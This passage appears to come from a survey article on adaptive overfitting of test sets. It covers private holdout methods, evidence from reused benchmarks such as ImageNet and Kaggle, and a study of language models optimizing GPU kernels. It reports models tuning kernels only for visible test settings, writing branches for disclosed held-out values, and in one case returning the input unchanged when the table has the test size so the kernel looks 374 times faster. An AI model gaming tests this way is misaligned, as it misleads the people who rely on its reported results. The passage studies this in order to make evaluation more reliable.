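| Older method: averages plus noise | √k/α² | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues | √k/α + 1/α² | 7,500 | 20,000 |
| For comparison: questions fixed in advance | 1/α² | 2,500 | 10,000 |

To protect k answers, the older method needs noise of about √k/(nε), where n is the number of holdout cases and ε is the privacy loss over the whole run. This noise must not exceed α. The privacy loss must also be no larger than about α, since otherwise the holdout averages themselves could differ too much from the population averages. Together, these conditions require about √k/α² cases.

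Gribelyuk and colleagues accept a larger privacy loss and let the plain holdout averages drift. They prove that some set of nearly equal weights on the same cases would still answer every question accurately. The tester doesn't know these weights, so it has to find them:

1. Divide the holdout into blocks and start with equal weights on the cases in each block.
2. For each question, compare the weighted averages of neighbouring blocks, using noise to keep the comparisons private.
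3. If two blocks disagree too much, adjust their weights to bring them closer together, and compare again.
4. Once they all agree, report the first block's average with some noise.

The last block keeps its equal weights and serves as an anchor. Each correction moves the weights closer to a set that works, so the number of corrections is limited. Blocks nearer the anchor need fewer corrections, so the tester can protect them more strongly without using more cases. This approach also avoids needing eight times as many cases to halve the error, as Lyu and Talwar found, because their result applies only if the answers must also be accurate for the tester's own sample.

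The new formula matches the limits that Hardt, Steinke and Ullman proved, up to logarithmic factors, so it can't be improved much in general. But a tester would need more than 7,500 cases in practice, because the proof multiplies the formula by some power of a logarithm. That logarithm is about 17 in this example at a 5% risk of error.

A simpler method is enough when there are few rounds of questions. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) suggests splitting the data if there are two rounds and adding noise if there are many. The coin-flip analysis had two rounds, since the analyst first checked the attributes and then tested the classifier. Using a different half of the holdout for each round would have given a valid result.

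### Does the tester need randomness and independent cases?

Most of these methods add random noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, prove that with a holdout of n cases, a tester without any randomness can fail after about n log n questions, while one that adds noise can answer about n². Their attack resembles the halving search that found the filter's secret width, but the analyst searches for the whole holdout. The analyst lists every holdout that fits the replies so far, works out how the tester would reply with each one, and then asks a question for which any accurate reply rules out at least a tenth of the list. For a holdout of 1,000 cases, about 94,000 questions are enough.

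The attack needs unlimited computing power, since the list starts with 20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible holdouts. Cohen and colleagues show that a tester facing an optimizer with realistic computing power doesn't need an outside source of randomness, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist. The tester can extract a few random bits from the holdout cases and stretch them into all the noise it needs, because the noise only has to be unpredictable to the optimizer.

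Independence between cases matters more in practice. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies samples whose cases can be related. It allows only questions for which a fresh sample would almost always give an accurate average. Even so, with n cases, methods that add noise can answer only about n adaptive questions instead of n². In the example behind the proof, the sample is a few distinct cases, each repeated many times. A holdout of 10,000 photographs taken in bursts has a similar weakness, because an optimizer that learns about one photograph also learns about the rest of its burst.

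### When a short list of cases helps the tester

A tester who knows every case that could occur can sometimes use a smaller holdout. Gribelyuk and colleagues show that such a tester can replace √k/α in their formula with √(log|U|)/α², where |U| is the number of possible cases, whenever that is smaller. Apart from logarithmic factors, this term doesn't grow with the number of questions.

Suppose the filter's makers don't know how common each width is among their users' photographs, and want to ask many questions about it. The tester starts with an estimate that gives all 3,801 widths equal shares, and answers each question from this estimate. The tester also checks each answer privately against the holdout, and adjusts the shares if the answer is too far off. Each adjustment improves the estimate, so only a limited number can be needed. After that, more questions reveal little about the holdout,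 because the answers come from the estimate.

For an error of 2 points, the new term is about 8,600 cases. With 10,000 questions, √k/α is only 5,000, so the new term doesn't help. With a million questions, √k/α is 50,000, and using the list of widths saves about 41,000 cases. The list of possible cases is far longer for questions about whole photographs. Even for small black-and-white photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, the new term is about 3.6 million cases, so it helps only beyond about five billion questions.

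Computing time is also a problem, because the tester has to update a share for every possible case. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) avoids this when the tester can sample from a known population and no case is more than a fixed number of times as common in the unknown population as in the known one. For example, the makers may have a large archive and know that their users' photographs are a selection of at least a tenth of it, without knowing how the users chose them. The computation is then feasible, and the number of holdout cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. But the number of cases also grows with 1/α⁴, which is 6.25 million for an error of 2 points, so the method is worthwhile only for very long runs of questions.

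The short list that misled the filter's makers contained only the few widths a tester was likely to choose. Here the list contains every case in the population, as on the website with four widths, so the optimizer has no other cases to neglect.

### A private holdout at the wrong width

The guarantees for Thresholdout, the Ladder and the newer methods all concern averages over the population the tester drew the holdout from. They don't protect against an optimizer that anticipates the held-out values or a claim that covers a wider population.

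In the earlier test at 2,048 pixels, the candidate with four fast routines scores about 95% on both the training photographs and the holdout. Thresholdout finds no gap between the two scores, so it reports 95% and uses none of its budget. The Ladder also reports 95%, although the candidate's score across all widths is only 40.1%.

If the tester had drawn the holdout widths at random from the whole range, Thresholdout would have found a gap of about 55 points and reported a score near 40%.

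## Why have heavily reused public test sets misled so little?

By worst-case calculations, the best-known test sets in machine learning could have become useless years ago. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and many researchers tuned their classifiers on the same 50,000 test images. Several groups have since checked such benchmarks against fresh data and found that the old scores were often too high, but that the classifiers that led on the old tests nearly always led on the new ones.

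### New photographs for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling that paid students had done originally. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. At least ten online workers judged whether each photograph showed the intended class, and the final set had 10,000 photographs.

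Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Original test | New test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
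| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Sampling error explains only about one point of the fall. The rest must come from reuse of the old test images or from a difference between the old and new populations. If reuse were the cause, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from, and gains on the old test should have been smaller on the new one. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

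Recht and colleagues therefore suspect that their new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool, all with correct labels. In one version, workers had picked each photograph for its class 73% of the time on average, and classifiers scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When the average was 85%, they scored 3.2 points lower, and when it was 93%, they scored 2.1 points higher. A small change in how people select photographs can thus move scores by about 14 points. But the original images averaged 71%, closest to the version with the largest fall, so the experiment doesn't show what made the new images harder.

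Recht and colleagues also point out that reuse might have inflated every score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. But Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that methods that predate ImageNet lost about as much accuracy as later ones, although their inventors could not have tuned them on its test images. This makes equal inflation less likely.

### Fresh cases from the same population

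A cleaner check needs test cases set aside at the start. The creators of MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark, prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000 from the original scans. They worked out the lost image-processing steps by adjusting their program until its output matched the known training digits.

After 25 years of experiments on the public digits, classifiers had slightly higher error rates on the recovered ones. LeNet5, an early neural network, went from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best classifier went from 0.24% to 0.32%, so both made about a third more mistakes. The classifiers ranked in almost the same order on both sets of digits.

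Some of the increase in error may be due to chance. Every classifier was tested on the same 10,000 public digits, so if those digits happened to be easy, all the error rates on them would have been too low. For a simple method that compares each digit with its nearest neighbours in the training data, the error rate rose from 2.95% to 3.19%, which is within its margin of error. LeNet5's increase was slightly larger than its margin of 0.2 points.

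Kaggle's competitions offer a similar check on a much larger scale. Kaggle normally splits the hidden labels at random into a public part, which determines the scores entrants see, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Both parts come from the same population, so the public score minus the private score estimates the inflation from reuse. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

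In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was less than 2 points in either direction, and these differences centred on zero. Five had larger differences. In one, the organizers hadn't split the data at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. The other three had between 90 and 209 cases in at least one part of the test. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

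Reuse did leave traces. Gaps between public and private scores were often larger than a random split would produce. This was especially common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. But the effects were small. In an insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of the top 10% were about one point too high.

An entrant who works harder at raising the public score can overfit to it more. In a 2014 competition to detect the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to overfitting, since the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve the public score.

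Later evidence broadly agrees with the 2019 findings but is less precise. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, reports that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variation. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a text-search competition in which the leader on 5,793 public queries could expect to come third or fourth on 45 private ones. This drop is weak evidence of overfitting because there were so few private queries.

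### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

Reuse has inflated test scores only slightly, partly because classifiers resemble one another. The union bound doesn't account for this. If two classifiers are right and wrong on the same images, the test set will overstate or understate the accuracy of both, so testing the second adds very little risk of a misleading score.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

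With 50,000 test images and typical accuracy, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that up to about 257,000 classifiers fixed in advance will each score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the measured similarity between classifiers raises that number about fourfold. If we also assume that all classifiers get the same easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest, it rises to about 100 million.

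These numbers are less reassuring for adaptive research, because the number of possible candidates doubles with every yes-or-no reply. The ordinary bound covers 17 rounds, the fourfold increase extends it to 19, and 100 million candidates are enough for 26. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can help much more if a small set of classifiers can represent all the possible candidates. That condition is hard to check, because the candidates include every classifier that researchers would have built if earlier results had been different.

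Automating the search for models doesn't necessarily make them less similar. Mania and colleagues also ran an automated search over neural network designs on CIFAR-10. Its candidates agreed on 97.5% of the images, compared with about 94% expected by chance at their accuracy. But the search could only choose among related networks trained on the same images. An optimizer that writes arbitrary code can produce candidates that make very different errors.

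Even a series of very similar candidates can reveal information about the test. In Gallego's attack, each of the six trial versions differed from the ordinary filter in only two of the 12 bands, yet the replies were enough to inflate the final score.

### A thousand possible labels

The number of classes also affects how much an optimizer can learn from a score. If a test has two classes, an optimizer that learns a label is wrong can infer the right one, but with 1,000 classes it still has 999 possibilities.

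Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*) show that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least about m times as many submissions to get the same score inflation with m classes as with two, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This holds as long as the number of submissions is small compared with the number of cases per class.

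A real attacker usually starts with a good classifier. Feldman and colleagues therefore took an existing ImageNet classifier and let their attack choose only between its two most likely labels for each image. This reduced the problem from 1,000 classes to two, but the attack inflated the score by only about 3 points in 5,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack on two-class labels gains about 8 points with a similar number of submissions per label.

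The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because tests with few classes have also held up well. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, and Kaggle's two-class Dogs vs. Cats competition wasn't among the five with large gaps.

This protection is also likely to be weak when an optimizer writes programs. The tester often reports whether each program passed or how fast it ran, so the optimizer has no long list of labels to guess. If the feedback shows which cases succeeded, the optimizer doesn't need to infer that from an average score, however many classes there are.

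### A classifier that fits in a paragraph

A modern neural network has millions of parameters, but a researcher can often describe how to train it in one paragraph. Arora and Zhang use this to bound how much reusing the test set could have inflated the network's score. There are only about 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits, so a classifier with a short description is one of relatively few.

The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up, knowing only what had been discovered by then. The description must allow this expert to train a new network that performs as well as the original, without copying its millions of parameters. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough because momentum was already well known. A technique that became popular later needs a full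 explanation, because researchers may have adopted it for its good results on this test set.

Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier. It took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encoded English and whether they assumed the expert already knew AlexNet's methods. The classifier's five best guesses omitted the right label for 4.49% of the images in the public test. With 95% confidence, the population error is at most 7.39% based on the shortest description and at most 9.49% based on the longest.

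Reuse can therefore have inflated ResNet-152's accuracy by at most 2.9 to 5 points, and possibly by much less. On Recht and colleagues' new images, five-guess accuracy fell by an average of 8.2 points, so if ResNet-152 is typical, reuse can't explain the whole drop.

A short description gives less protection when the test is small. Six bits are enough to describe the final program to anyone who knows the general design of Gallego's attack, but with only 48 test cases, the program's score was still about 14 points too high.

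An optimizer that writes code can also add a special rule for each case it learns about, but every rule makes the description longer. The tester can prevent this by limiting the description's length, as Bertran and colleagues did with the short prompts they gave to fresh agents. This limit protects the test only if the fresh agent, like the sleeping expert, hasn't seen the test data or results from it. A language model trained after a public benchmark appeared may have seen both.

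### Researchers who don't behave like attackers

The attacks that reach the worst-case limits submit deliberately bad or random candidates and combine the replies. Researchers usually want a better classifier, so they submit their best attempts. Recht and colleagues suggest that two other common practices may also limit overfitting. Researchers tend to build on results that beat the previous best and ignore the others, much as the Ladder does. They also train most of their networks by similar methods on the same data, and discard those that don't fit the training data well.

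Feldman and colleagues think their attacks are too elaborate for a well-meaning researcher to carry out by accident. That is plausible for ImageNet, but in Dwork and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, a routine analysis was enough to overfit the holdout.

Arora and Zhang object to explanations that depend on researchers' habits. One such explanation is that researchers make little use of papers more than a year or two old, which would limit how much information about the test accumulates. Arora and Zhang consider this untestable, and anyone relying on it would have no warning when the habit changed.

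Automated search can change several of these habits at once. A program can keep every result, read the outcome of each case and try thousands of small changes too tedious for a person. The good record of ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore weak evidence of how long a small test would stay valid against such an optimizer.

### When rankings survive and scores don't

A test can score every candidate wrongly and still rank them correctly. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to testing the classifiers on the same cases.

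Suppose classifier A gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and classifier B gets 170 wrong. They share 160 mistakes, so A alone is wrong on 40 digits and B alone on 10. Only these 50 digits matter for the comparison, and such an uneven split is very unlikely if the two are equally good. Yadav and Bottou calculate that B's lead remains convincing at 95% confidence even if it is one of 4,545 comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 tests the margin of error for A's error rate is half a percentage point, too wide to distinguish A's 2% from B's 1.7%.

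The 4,545 comparisons have to be fixed in advance. If each depends on earlier results, a list of that length covers only 12 rounds of yes-or-no replies. The calculation explains why rankings stay valid longer than scores, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay valid for decades.

Rankings can also fail when some candidates are tuned to the test more than others. A blur filter that scores 60% at every width is better over the whole population than the one with four fast routines, but it would lose to that filter in a test at 2,048 pixels.

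### Giving every model the same preparation

Language models differ in this way because their developers choose different training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call one form of preparation *training on the test task*. For example, a developer might train a model on many multiple-choice questions because popular benchmarks use that format. The training data needn't include any of the test questions.

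Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Models trained after November 2023 beat older models trained with the same amount of computation by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

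Researchers tested this explanation using only older models, comparing those given the extra training with the same models without it. The trained models scored about 9 and 22 points higher, similar to the original gaps between new and old models. Giving both groups further training removed the difference again.

Newer models had no significant advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in the usual format, which checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models had a large advantage. This is more evidence that newer models had not simply memorised the questions and answers, because we would then expect them to do better in the original format too.

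The same preparation also makes rankings from different tests agree more. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Before extra training, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. After each model had trained on examples for each benchmark, the figure was about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement between GSM8K and another mathematics test, using reinforcement learning without a separate training set.

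Comparing models after equal preparation helps a buyer who plans to adapt one to a particular task. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how well a model will work unchanged. It also doesn't make a score valid for a wider population. If the makers of two blur filters both wrote fast routines for the test widths, the comparison would be fairer, but neither score would show how the filters handle other widths.

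A fresh set of test questions wouldn't reveal this kind of preparation if it used the same format. A model that has practised multiple choice will also do well on new multiple-choice questions, so its score may be accurate for questions of that kind. The score becomes misleading when someone uses it to claim that the model knows more than a model with less practice in the format.

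## Can an optimizer defeat a holdout it has never been scored on?

In several cases in Gallego's experiment with GPU programs, a language model prepared for a held-out value that it had been told or could guess. In many more, a program did well on the visible tests and badly on the held-out one, so the holdout exposed a misleading visible score. An optimizer defeats a holdout only when its program passes the holdout but does badly on other cases that the claim covers.

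### Sixty-five searches for faster programs

A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of copies of a small program at once. Programmers call the program a *kernel* and each running copy a *thread*. The chip can do only so much arithmetic and move only so much data per second, which limits a kernel's speed. Each thread also has a few *registers*, its own very fast storage, and slows down when its data no longer fit in them.

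Gallego (2026), in *Metal-Sci*, introduced ten scientific tasks for an Apple M1 Pro chip, such as simulating waves, magnets and molecules. For the later experiment, Gallego added twelve tasks from cryptography, such as hashing and arithmetic with very large numbers. Three language models worked on them separately: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each run began with a correct but slow kernel and usually lasted 10 to 15 rounds:

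1. The model received the task description, the best kernel so far and the results of its last attempt.
2. It wrote a new kernel.
3. The tester ran this kernel on three visible configurations and reported whether each output was correct and how fast the kernel was.
4. If the new kernel had a higher score than the best one so far, it took its place.

A kernel scored zero if any output was wrong. Otherwise, its score was the geometric mean of its speeds across configurations, each expressed as a share of the hardware ceiling. For example, a kernel that reaches 10%, 20% and 40% of the ceiling on three configurations scores 20%, the cube root of the product. Doubling the speed on any one of them raises this score by 26%, so an optimizer can concentrate on whichever configuration is easiest to improve.

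After the last round, the tester ran the best kernel on a fourth, held-out configuration. The models never received a result from it, which rules out the feedback attacks described earlier.

In nine of the ten scientific tasks, the held-out configuration used a size between two visible ones. In eleven of the twelve cryptographic tasks, it changed something that was the same in all three visible configurations, such as the prime used for the arithmetic or the distribution of the data. For those eleven tasks, the visible scores held no information about how a kernel would handle the change.

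### Thirty-seven of 53 gains carried over

In 53 of the 65 runs the models completed, the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible configurations. Gallego counted a gain as transferring if the kernel was also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the held-out configuration. Of the 53 gains, 37 transferred and 16, or 30%, did not. The failure rate was similar in the two suites, at 9 of 32 for cryptography and 7 of 21 for science. Of the 16 kernels that failed, ten were slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration, four ran at about the same speed and two gave wrong results.

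It was possible to do well on the held-out configurations. In a task that checks table lookups, GPT-5.5's kernel was 46 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible configurations and 27 times as fast on the held-out one, which used a different prime. In a task that adds points on an elliptic curve, Opus wrote a kernel with no special cases for particular curves. It was 2.70 times as fast on the visible curve and 2.71 times as fast on the held-out one.

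Gallego had each failure audited and sorted by cause.

| Grade | Cause | Cases | Example | Visible speed | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The kernel is fast for the visible settings and neglected elsewhere | 9 | Opus, sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| B | Code that no visible test runs is wrong | 2 | Gemini, table lookups | 36.5× | Wrong result |
| C | The kernel has code for a disclosed held-out value | 4, all counted as passes | Gemini, Keccak hashing | 10.4× | 15.7× |
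| D | The method suits the statistics of the visible tests | 3 | Gemini, bucket sums | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign | The hardware leaves no room for a gain | 2 | Gemini, Goldilocks transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

### Fast on the tests and slow elsewhere

In the sumcheck task, a kernel multiplies corresponding entries from d tables of numbers and adds up the results. All three visible configurations had d = 2. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch for d = 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". This branch has no loop and needs only three multiplications for each pair of entries, while all other values of d use a general loop. The held-out configuration had d = 3, where the kernel ran at 0.90 times the speed of the starting kernel. GPT-5.5's kernel was 4.28 times as fast on the held-out configuration, so a large gain was possible.

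The held-out configuration also used a different prime, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the branch for d = 2. When Gallego ran Opus on this task again, the new kernel had no such branch, but Opus had sped up multiplication only for the visible prime. The kernel was 5.3 times as fast on the visible configurations and again about 0.89 times as fast on the held-out one. Optimizing only for the visible prime was therefore enough to produce a shortfall of this size.

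The closest match to the blur filter with four fast routines is GPT-5.5's kernel for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. It has handwritten routines for the three visible grid sizes, 32, 64 and 128 points per side. For any other size, it uses a direct method that *Metal-Sci* shows in full. At 256 points per side, this method does 256 multiplications for each output along each side, while the starting kernel goes through eight short stages. GPT-5.5's kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible grids, but 0.23 times as fast at the held-out size of 256.

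GPT-5.5 didn't write a routine for the next number after 32, 64 and 128, even though that number is easy to guess, just as 2,048 was for the filter. So a holdout at a predictable value still exposed the problem.

A kernel can also favour the visible configurations without having a branch for them. One task multiplies binary numbers without carrying. Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine so that each thread looks up partial results in a 16-entry table. On the visible configurations, each thread uses the routine three times, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting one. The held-out configuration has larger numbers, so each thread uses the routine 15 times. The compiler inserts a copy of the routine for each use, so the tables no longer fit in the registers, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the starting speed.

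This kernel gives correct results, and a search of its code for suspicious conditions would find nothing. In ten rounds of recorded reasoning, Opus never mentioned the held-out kind of multiplication. Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for the same task that were more than four times as fast on the held-out configuration.

### Code that no visible test runs

The two kernels with wrong results failed because nobody had tested the faulty code. In the table-lookup task, Gemini wrote separate arithmetic for two primes, but all the visible configurations used the same prime. The code for the other prime contains a constant of about 9.2 billion that is too large by five. No visible test ran that code, so the search kept a kernel that was 36.5 times as fast but wrong for the held-out prime. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant, and its kernel is the one whose speedup was 46 times on the visible configurations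 and 27 times on the held-out ones.

Opus made a different mistake in a task that required drawing random samples in d dimensions. It wrote routines for the visible values of d, which were 8, 16 and 32, and sent every other value to the routine for 32. When d was 24, a held-out value, that routine processed 32 entries even though the data had only 24. The samples looked plausible, but their covariance, which describes how the dimensions vary together, was about ten standard errors from the correct value.

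Both mistakes can happen even when the optimizer isn't trying to look good. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical errors in kernels and checked which tests found them. One faulty kernel passed all ten tests that used regular sizes but failed six of ten that used sizes chosen to strain it, such as 3 instead of 256. This shows that testing more cases at regular sizes may not help, though it doesn't measure how often language models make such errors, since Sarkar planted them.

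A search that keeps faster kernels adds to this risk. It rewards a complicated special routine if the visible cases run faster, and it can't penalise errors in code those cases never run.

### A method that suits only one kind of data

One cryptographic task sorts points into buckets and adds up the points in each bucket. The points are spread evenly over the buckets in the visible data, but one bucket receives about 38% of them in the held-out data.

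Gemini's kernel assigns each bucket to a single thread, which adds up that bucket's points one after another. This works well when the threads have about equal work. On the held-out data, one thread has more than a third of the work while the others wait, and the gain fell from 6.87 times to 1.02 times. Opus's kernel uses a shared list sized for evenly spread data, with a slow fallback for when the list overflows. Its gain fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times. Neither kernel checks which configuration it is running on, so an auditor who looked only for such checks would miss both.

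Gallego puts two smaller failures by Opus in the same group. In a magnet simulation, Opus's final kernel was faster on the smallest visible grid but ran at 0.96 times the starting speed on both larger ones. The geometric mean still rose, so the search kept the kernel. On the held-out grid, which was also large, it ran at 0.94 times. In a fluid simulation, a similar choice gave 1.46 times the starting speed on the visible grids and 0.97 times on the held-out one.

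The two benign cases don't need that explanation. In one, a wave simulation, Opus's gain came from the smallest visible grid, where arithmetic limits the speed. On the held-out grid, the starting and final kernels both reached 97% of the hardware ceiling, which left almost no room for improvement.

### Passing with the answer in the instructions

Three task descriptions named the held-out value by mistake. The one for Keccak hashing specified a variant called SHAKE128 for the held-out test and gave its settings. Gemini's final kernel checks for exactly those settings and has a fast routine for them. The description of a task based on the Kyber encryption standard gave two possible values for the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around: 3329 and 8380417. The visible configurations all used 3329, but GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each value.

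Four final kernels contained code of this kind, and all four passed the holdout easily. They are fast at the held-out values, but the models that wrote them had those values in advance, so the result is poor evidence of their speed at other values. To show that the held-out scores were too high, a tester would have to run the kernels on another value that the models did not have.

Gallego then tested whether the disclosure was responsible. Each model did two new runs on each of the three tasks, one with the original description and one with the held-out value removed. With the original description, four of the nine final kernels had a branch for the disclosed value. With the value removed, those four branches disappeared. GPT-5.5 did write code for the held-out value in one task without being told it, but that value was 32 bytes, a standard hash length, and the kernel was equally well tuned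 for other lengths.

This is fairly good evidence that disclosure leads models to write such branches, but much weaker evidence that it helps them pass. Seven of nine kernels passed with the value disclosed, and eight of nine passed without it. In the hashing tasks, the held-out configuration uses the same core calculation as the visible ones, so a good general kernel was fast there anyway.

The Kyber task is the only one where disclosure may have turned a failure into a pass. With the value disclosed, GPT-5.5's new kernel ran at 2.31 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration. With the value removed, its kernel was tuned for 3329 and ran at 0.68 times the starting speed. But the other two models did better after the removal, and the comparison is even harder to interpret because they had also seen the value in their original runs.

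| Model | Original run, value disclosed | New run, value disclosed | New run, value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.21× | Wrong result | 2.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96× | 0.54× | 2.17× |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08× | 2.31× | 0.68× |

Opus went from a pass to a wrong result with the same description, and Gemini went from 3.96 times to 0.54 times. Across all nine runs, four of six kernels passed with the value disclosed and two of three passed without it, which is the same rate. GPT-5.5's code makes it plausible that disclosure helped in that case, but a drop from 2.31 to 0.68 is no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

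*KernelBench-Verified* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reports a similar experiment. They found four kernels that used shortcuts suited to the test inputs, which the models had seen in their instructions. When they removed the inputs from the instructions and asked for new kernels, the shortcuts disappeared. This is consistent with Gallego's result, although some of these shortcuts might also have disappeared if the researchers had asked again without changing the instructions.

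### Tuning for known sizes is normal engineering

A kernel built for a single size works well for someone who needs only that size. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel that processes 64 channels of data. Because the number 64 appears in the code, the compiler can write out all 64 steps without a loop and keep the intermediate results in registers. The kernel is 2.2 times as fast as the standard version, and much of that gain would disappear if it had to accept any number of channels. Experienced programmers also tailor code to particular sizes. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a kernel-writing contest entry whose main design features include choosing code according to the expected sizes.

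Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the sizes fixed in their hidden tests and change only the input values. They also asked two language models to look for cheating in 453 fast kernels. Both models flagged the same six, but the researchers cleared two because those kernels had only hard-coded a size.

Another kernel in their study shows a limit of this defence. The task was to replace every negative number in a table with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the table is exactly the size used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. This kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as the standard version. For tables of any other size, it does the calculation properly.

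Like Opus's sumcheck kernel, GPT-5.5's kernel checks for the test configuration and treats it specially. But Opus's special branch gives the right answer whenever d = 2, while GPT-5.5's gives a wrong answer for any table of the test size that contains a negative number. A holdout with a new size, like most of those in Gallego's scientific suite, would not catch this error. A holdout with negative numbers would, but it would miss the Fourier transform kernel that is slow at 256. Each holdout provides evidence about the property it varies, but little about the other.

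For someone who only uses d = 2, Opus's sumcheck kernel is an eightfold improvement. Gallego wanted kernels that would work for other settings, and the instructions required the models to read those settings at run time instead of fixing them in the code. But the instructions also defined the score as the average over the visible sizes, and the feedback didn't reward speed anywhere else, so the models optimized for the visible sizes. Whether or not this counts as gaming, the visible score is a poor guide to performance at other settings.

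Gallego agrees that special routines can be harmless, and both papers include examples. In one hashing task, Opus wrote and tuned a separate routine for each of the three widths that the instructions allowed. Its held-out gain was genuine but, at 1.06 times, only just large enough to count. In a task with long chains of hashes, Opus used one well-tuned routine for both possible lengths and was about 17 times as fast on each.

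The clearest example is the sampling task in which Opus failed at d = 24. GPT-5.5 wrote special routines for d = 8, 16, 24 and 32, although 24 was not among the visible values, and a general routine for other values. Its kernel achieved an 18.6x speedup at d = 24. Gemini's kernel had no special routine for 24 and achieved a 17.6x speedup, so anticipating the held-out value gained GPT-5.5 very little.

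### How firm is the 30%?

The 95% Wilson interval for 16 failures among 53 gains is 20% to 44%. The gains aren't independent, because up to three models worked on each task and faced the same held-out configuration. Grouping the gains by task to account for this changes the interval only slightly, to 16% to 44%. Neither interval covers the larger uncertainty that comes from Gallego's choice of tasks and held-out values. Different choices could have produced a very different failure rate.

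The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Dropping the two benign cases leaves 14 failures, or 26%. Adding the four kernels with code for a disclosed value then brings the count to 18, or 34%. The 1.05 threshold also matters. Under it, Opus's bucket kernel counts as a success even though its speedup fell from 8.36x to 1.18x. If a kernel had to keep at least half of its improvement over the starting speed, about nine of the 37 successes would become failures, raising the rate to 47%. That rule would be too strict in some cases, since changing the configuration can leave less room for improvement.

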